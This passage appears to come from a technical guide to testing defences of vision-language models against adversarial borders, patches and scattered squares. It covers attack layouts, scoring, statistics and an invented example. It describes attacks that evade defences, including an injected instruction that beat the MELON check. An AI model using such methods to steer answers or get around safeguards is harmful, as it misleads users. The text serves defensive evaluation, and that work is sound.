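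An attack should count as successful only if the pattern escapes removal and still produces the attacker's result. Nasr and colleagues applied a similar rule to text, using a search that received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Three of the four detectors they tested let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

A gradient can't change the layout of an attack by itself, so against masks and crops the tester has to try different layouts, optimise a pattern for each and keep the most damaging. Against PatchCleanser with masks for one patch, the obvious layouts to try are two distant patches and a strip longer than the mask. Against a crop, the obvious choice is a frame just inside the part that remains. The tester should also try attacks that the certificate covers. None can succeed on a certified image, so a single success means that the software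 or the proof contains a mistake.

An attack can evade a defence that queries the model a second time by behaving differently on that query. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs an agent again with a harmless request to summarise and checks whether it still takes the same actions. An attack that ignored this check succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker had full details of the defence, the attacker's search produced an instruction to ignore the malicious instructions if the model was summarising, and success rose to 95%.

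An image can do something similar, as AnyDoor's border did with its trigger word. A tester can therefore train a border that changes the model's answer to the user's own question but leaves its answers to PDA's simpler questions correct. In its full form, PDA never gives the model the user's exact wording, so this border would fail against it. A defence that compares the original answer with the answers to reworded questions could flag the disagreement, so the tester should instead train the border against that defence to make the model give the same wrong answer to every wording.

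## What should a test across layouts contain?

A defender who optimises a border through their own defence learns how well the defence stops that border. To claim protection against confined patterns in general, they also need to attack with other layouts and score them all the same way. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a VLM defence. The closest precedent comes from attacks on image classifiers, where *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapted one search method to scattered pixels, 20 by 20 patches and frames 2 pixels wide.

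Most of the scoring and comparison rules in the protocol below come from published studies. The set of layouts, the ways of matching them, the control patterns and the number of patterns are proposals that nobody has yet tried together.

### The set of layouts

The sizes in this table are for a 336 by 336 image with cells of 14 by 14 pixels. The layouts in each row cover nearly the same number of pixels.

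| Share of the image | Border | One patch | Scattered 14×14 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | none | 28×28 | 4 |
| 3.5% | 3 pixels | 63×63 | 20 |
| 7% | 6 pixels | 89×89 | 40 |
| 14% | 12 pixels | 125×125 | 80 |

The first row has no border because even a one-pixel frame covers 1.2% of the image.

The test should include whole-image noise with limits of 8/255 and 16/255 as a reference. A tester who can't reproduce a defence's published results on faint noise may have installed it wrongly, and shouldn't draw conclusions about borders yet. Lin and colleagues first ran their purifiers on the original papers' data, and every published accuracy fell within the 95% interval around the accuracy they measured.

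The tester should try each scattered arrangement twice, once exactly on the cells and once shifted 7 pixels down and to the right, so that each square covers a quarter of each of four cells. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) replaced whole cells of 16 by 16 pixels, fitting the new colours to each image. Replacing one cell, 0.5% of the picture, fooled a small vision transformer on 61.5% of images, and replacing four fooled it on all of them. A ResNet (an older type of network) of similar size and with the same training was fooled on 30.6% and 87.2%. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that patches made this way have to line up exactly with the cells. The tester should therefore optimise a new pattern for the shifted squares, because moving the old one would test only how fragile that pattern is.

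Gradients are poorly suited to choosing which pixels or cells to change, because positions can't change in tiny steps. Croce and colleagues instead used random search, which changes a few positions and colours at random, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats. With 50 pixels changed per image, the attack made the classifier VGG-16 wrong on 98.2% of images, using only the model's output scores. A gradient attack with full access to the weights reached 87.0%. For scattered squares, a tester could search for positions at random and optimise the colours with gradients.

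The test also needs at least one layout that the defence's developers didn't plan for. The tester should choose it before seeing any results and keep it out of the defence's training and tuning. A 6-pixel frame moved 12 pixels in from the edge is a good general choice. It covers 6.5% of the image, and a defence that treats only the outermost pixels will miss it.

### Where to put a patch

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured how much a patch's position matters. Their dataset, PatchMap, uses universal patches that other researchers had optimised. They placed each patch on ImageNet photographs at 12,544 grid positions, spaced 2 pixels apart, and recorded ResNet-50's label for each position. The table shows how often a patch designed to look like a plate changed a correct label.

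| Position | 50×50 patch (5% of the image) | 25×25 patch (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four preset positions near the centre | 32% | 15% |
| Random | 39% | 19% |
| Over the main object | 46% | 21% |
| Best position for each image | 84% | 79% |

For the third row, a separate segmentation model found the object, so the attacker needed no access to the classifier. The last row counts a success if any of the thousands of positions changes the label, so it is an upper bound that few attackers could reach. Some of those positions may work only because the patch hides part of the object. Still, a tester who tried only the preset positions would measure less than half of what the larger patch can do.

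The size of the dataset is unclear. Kimhi and colleagues describe tests on all 50,000 validation images, but the 110 million model runs they report would cover less than 1% of the combinations. They also say that a 10 by 10 patch covers about 2% of the image, but it covers 0.2%.

Position may matter less for VLMs, which mostly use vision transformers. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, patches fooled the transformer about equally often everywhere, while the ResNet was most vulnerable near the centre. But Gu and colleagues optimised a new patch for each position, whereas Kimhi and colleagues moved patches they had already optimised. A defence can also make position matter, for example if all its crops include the centre.

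Four positions would cover the main cases: a corner, the middle of an edge, the centre, and the part of the image the question asks about. The first three are the same in every image, so the tester can optimise a pattern for each. The fourth changes with the image, so its pattern needs to be optimised at many positions.

Every confined layout also needs a plain grey control of the same shape. If a grey patch over a price tag causes as many wrong answers as the optimised one, the attack works by hiding the price. In a related check on their web-shop attack, Lin and colleagues had two people classify product photos. They classified the attacked photos at least as accurately as the clean ones, so each page still had a clear correct answer.

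### Three ways to match layouts

The table of layouts matches them by number of pixels, which is easy to reproduce. But layouts with the same number of pixels can touch very different numbers of cells. Squares on the grid need 18,032 pixels to touch the same 92 cells as a 6-pixel border, more than twice as many pixels as the border uses. Squares off the grid need only 4,508.

The choice between matching layouts by pixels and by cells can therefore change which layout looks most dangerous. Suppose 40 squares off the grid do exactly as much damage as the border, which has nearly the same number of pixels. To match the border by cells, the tester would have to remove 17 squares. The remaining 23 would probably do less damage, so the border would look more dangerous than the squares. Squares on the grid would move up the ranking, because their number would rise from 40 to 92.

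A third option is to make the layouts equally visible to people. The tester shows volunteers a clean and an attacked version of a picture and asks them to pick the altered one. The tester then adjusts the size or contrast of each layout until volunteers are right equally often for every layout, say 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The tester should also ask separately whether anything looks suspicious.

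Ranking the layouts by visibility can give yet another order. A 12-pixel border might pass as a picture frame, while a much smaller patch on somebody's face would be obvious. Visibility also depends on the photograph. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, made scattered changes almost invisible by confining them to areas with a lot of variation and avoiding straight edges. A universal attacker can't fit the pattern to unseen pictures in this way, so the same pattern may be hard to spot on foliage and obvious against the sky. The volunteers should therefore see it on many different photographs.

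It makes sense to match layouts by pixel count in the main comparison and list the cell count beside each result. Since the test includes several sizes of each layout, readers can also roughly compare layouts at equal cell counts. The study with volunteers takes more work, so the tester could limit it to the most damaging layouts.

### Scoring the answers

Exact match, which Li and colleagues use, is the strictest score for steering. Anyone can reproduce it, but it misses attacks that nearly work. A reply with the attacker's link in a slightly different sentence would count as a failure, even though the link does the harm. Longer targets are also harder to match, although Li and colleagues averaged 83% with two ten-word targets and only 54% with five four-word targets.

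A tester therefore also needs a looser score for steering and a separate one for disruption. Liu and Lao designed VisInject to measure the two separately, using faint noise over the whole image. They optimised 21 universal images, one for each combination of seven target phrases and three groups of models. They then converted each into noise and added it to seven pictures, which gave 147 attacked pictures. The groups contained two, three and four models, and each model answered 15 questions about each picture, so the number of answer pairs was

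$$7\times7\times(2+3+4)\times15=6{,}615 .$$

Each pair consists of a model's answers to the same question about the clean picture and the attacked one. A string comparison checked whether the wording had changed. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded how far the attacked answer differed from the clean one (none, slight, substantial or complete) and how much of the attacker's target it contained (none, weak, partial or confirmed). The order of the two answers varied at random, because language models can favour whichever comes first.

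| Model | Wording changed | Substantial or complete change | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |

Liu and Lao describe the gap between disruption and steering as roughly 90-fold. That matches the string comparison, but the gap is about 62-fold by the language model's grades. Pooling the figures also obscures differences between models, since BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs.

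Only 50 pairs contained any target content. Of these, 31 contained only a related theme, 17 contained a close variant such as "account number" for "card number", and two contained the target phrase itself. The rate was highest for a scanned bill (1.38%) and a screenshot of code (1.16%). A test that used only photographs of animals and people could miss such cases, although a screenshot of a chat produced none.

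Liu and Lao checked the grades with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for target content and 0.64 for disruption, values that usually count as substantial agreement. But the second grader, which they call a human labeller, was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models could make the same mistakes, so a tester should have people check every answer that the grader marks as steered, along with a random sample of the rest.

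The grey control also helps measure disruption. A model may reword its answer after any small change to the picture, so the relevant figure is how much more often the optimised pattern disrupts answers than the control does. For whole-image noise, the control is random noise of the same strength.

Together with robust accuracy and the loss of accuracy on clean images, these scores show what kind of failure remains. The tester also has to state which images each percentage covers. Robust accuracy should cover every test image, while the steering rate should exclude images for which the clean answer already contains the target.

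### Comparing defences at equal clean cost

Almost any defence can gain robustness by damaging the image more. Lin and colleagues therefore compared defences that lowered performance on clean images by similar amounts. For each purifier, they ran each simpler method at the setting with the largest drop in clean performance that didn't exceed the purifier's. Their four-step purifier lowered clean performance by 3.0 points on web-shop pages, so they compared it with JPEG at quality 60, reduction to three bits per colour, and added noise of 8 steps.

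The purifier's 45-point lead in robust accuracy depends heavily on this choice. JPEG compression at quality 10 would have narrowed the lead to 17 points, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.5 points.

Matching defences by clean accuracy loss is only as accurate as the measurements of that loss. On the 200 clean pages, JPEG appeared to lose less accuracy at quality 60 than at quality 75 (3.0 and 4.0 points), although quality 60 removes more detail. Added noise of 24 steps kept 48.3% robust accuracy but lost 4.0 points of clean accuracy, one point too many to be included. Such accidents matter little when the gap is 45 points, but they could account for a gap of five. It is safer to plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy loss for every setting, using several hundred clean images.

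#### A fixed rule for random defences

A defence that makes random choices can turn the same image into several different answers. Lin and colleagues call the rule for combining them a readout, and used three:

- **Vote** takes the most common answer from $k$ runs.
- **Mean** averages the accuracy of $k$ separate runs, which estimates how well a single run would do.
- **Logit** averages the model's scores for each option over $k$ runs, then picks the option with the highest average.

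The rule can matter as much as the defence. With voting, the four-step purifier lost 4.0 points of clean accuracy on text instead of 10.8. For each defence and task, Lin and colleagues chose the rule with the highest accuracy on clean development images and kept it for the attacked ones. This stops a tester from trying every rule on the attacked images and reporting only the best result.

The rule should also match how the defence will run in practice. Accuracy measured by a vote over 20 copies doesn't apply to a service that purifies each image once. If attackers can try repeatedly, the tester should also report the strict count.

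### Running the real software

The tester should put the pattern on the original full-resolution file and save it in the format the service receives. The service's own software should then do everything else, including any resizing, tiling and defence. The attack also has to be designed for these steps, or it may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence.

Li and colleagues' driving images, which measure 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, show why this matters for borders. If the software squeezes such an image into a 336 by 336 square, a frame that should end up 6 pixels wide has to start about 34 pixels wide at the sides and 19 at the top and bottom. If the software keeps only the middle square instead, the sides of the frame disappear.

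Small details of the defence's software can also change the result. Lin and colleagues' four-step purifier had a robust accuracy of between 85.0% and 87.5% with tiles 224 or 256 pixels apart, but 74.2% with tiles 128 pixels apart. A tester who purifies small square images in one piece would not see this effect.

### How many images and how many patterns

If an attack fails on all 60 test images, its true success rate could still be about 6%. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate when an attack succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent images:

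$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. With no successes, the upper end is $z^2/(n+z^2)$. That is 6.0% for 60 images and 1.3% for 300, and it takes 381 images to get below 1%.

The formula assumes independent trials, but fifteen questions about one picture aren't independent. Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs come from 147 attacked pictures, which come from seven clean pictures and 21 universal images. An interval that treated all the pairs as independent would be far too narrow.

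A test should compare two defences on the same images, so that a few hard images affect both. Lin and colleagues resampled their test pages 10,000 times, with replacement, and computed the difference between the defences in each sample. The purifier led by 45 points, with an interval of 30.8 to 55.8 points. They were comparing it with the best of several simpler methods, so they picked the best simpler method again in each sample.

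#### One pattern is one sample

Testing one border on a thousand images measures precisely how well that border works, but gives little information about the next border an attacker might make. In Li and colleagues' experiment with different training sets, a 6-pixel frame optimised on 10 images succeeded against Qwen on 85% of the test images, one optimised on 20 succeeded on 63%, and one optimised on 30 succeeded on 85%. The test images stayed the same, and extra training images shouldn't weaken an attack, so the dip probably comes from chance in the optimisation or the choice of training images.

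If success rates vary between patterns with a standard deviation of 15 points, an estimate of the attack method's average success rate from one pattern has a standard error of at least 15 points, however many images the tester adds. With five independent patterns, the standard error falls to about 7 points. The tester should repeat the whole optimisation for each pattern, with new training images and new starting colours.

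Even five patterns are a small sample. If all five fail, up to 43% of the attacker's attempts could still produce a working pattern, by the Wilson formula. If 20 patterns are tested and all fail, the limit is 16%. Attackers can keep trying and use only their best pattern, so the tester should report every pattern's result as well as the average.

Doing this for every setting would take a lot of computation. The protocol has 30 settings: two noise limits, three borders, 16 combinations of patch size and position, eight scattered arrangements and one unplanned layout. Making one pattern for each would take about a week on one data-centre GPU, by the earlier estimate for a four-step purifier. The tester could then make four more patterns for the worst setting of each layout, which adds 24 runs. As with restarts, they should choose those settings using the selection images, not the test images.

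### An invented example

The defence and all the numbers in this example are invented. The defence crops 6 pixels from each side of the image and purifies the rest. On 300 clean images, the model answers 80% correctly without the defence and 76% with it, a drop of 4 points. For each row, the tester has optimised five patterns through the defence. "Strongest pattern" means the one that did the most damage on the selection images, and all the percentages come from the test images.

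| Layout | Accuracy with control | Robust accuracy, average of five patterns | Robust accuracy, strongest pattern | Steering, strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 16/255 | 75% | 70% | 67% | 1% |
| Border, 6 pixels | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0% |
| Border, 12 pixels | 75% | 58% | 49% | 9% |
| Patch, 125×125, centre | 60% | 55% | 50% | 6% |
| 80 squares on the grid | 68% | 52% | 44% | 12% |
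| 80 squares off the grid | 68% | 61% | 57% | 4% |
| 6-pixel frame, 12 pixels inside the edge (unplanned) | 74% | 41% | 28% | 31% |

The 6-pixel border has no effect because the crop removes it. The crop leaves the inner half of the 12-pixel border, which does much more damage. Most of the damage from the central patch comes from hiding part of the picture. A grey patch alone lowers accuracy from 76% to 60%, and the optimised colours lower the average by only 5 more points.

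The squares do more damage when they align with the grid, so a defender might add random shifts. That defence would need its own test, using patterns optimised with the shifts applied.

The average robust accuracy over all seven rows is 59%, but this is a poor measure of safety. The defender could raise it by testing more borders that the crop removes, and an attacker would just choose the frame inside the edge. Against the strongest version of that frame, the model answers 28% of images correctly (95% interval 23% to 33%). If attackers can alter any part of the image, 28% is the highest robust accuracy the defender can claim from this test. A defender whose website confines attackers to the outermost 6 pixels could claim 76%.
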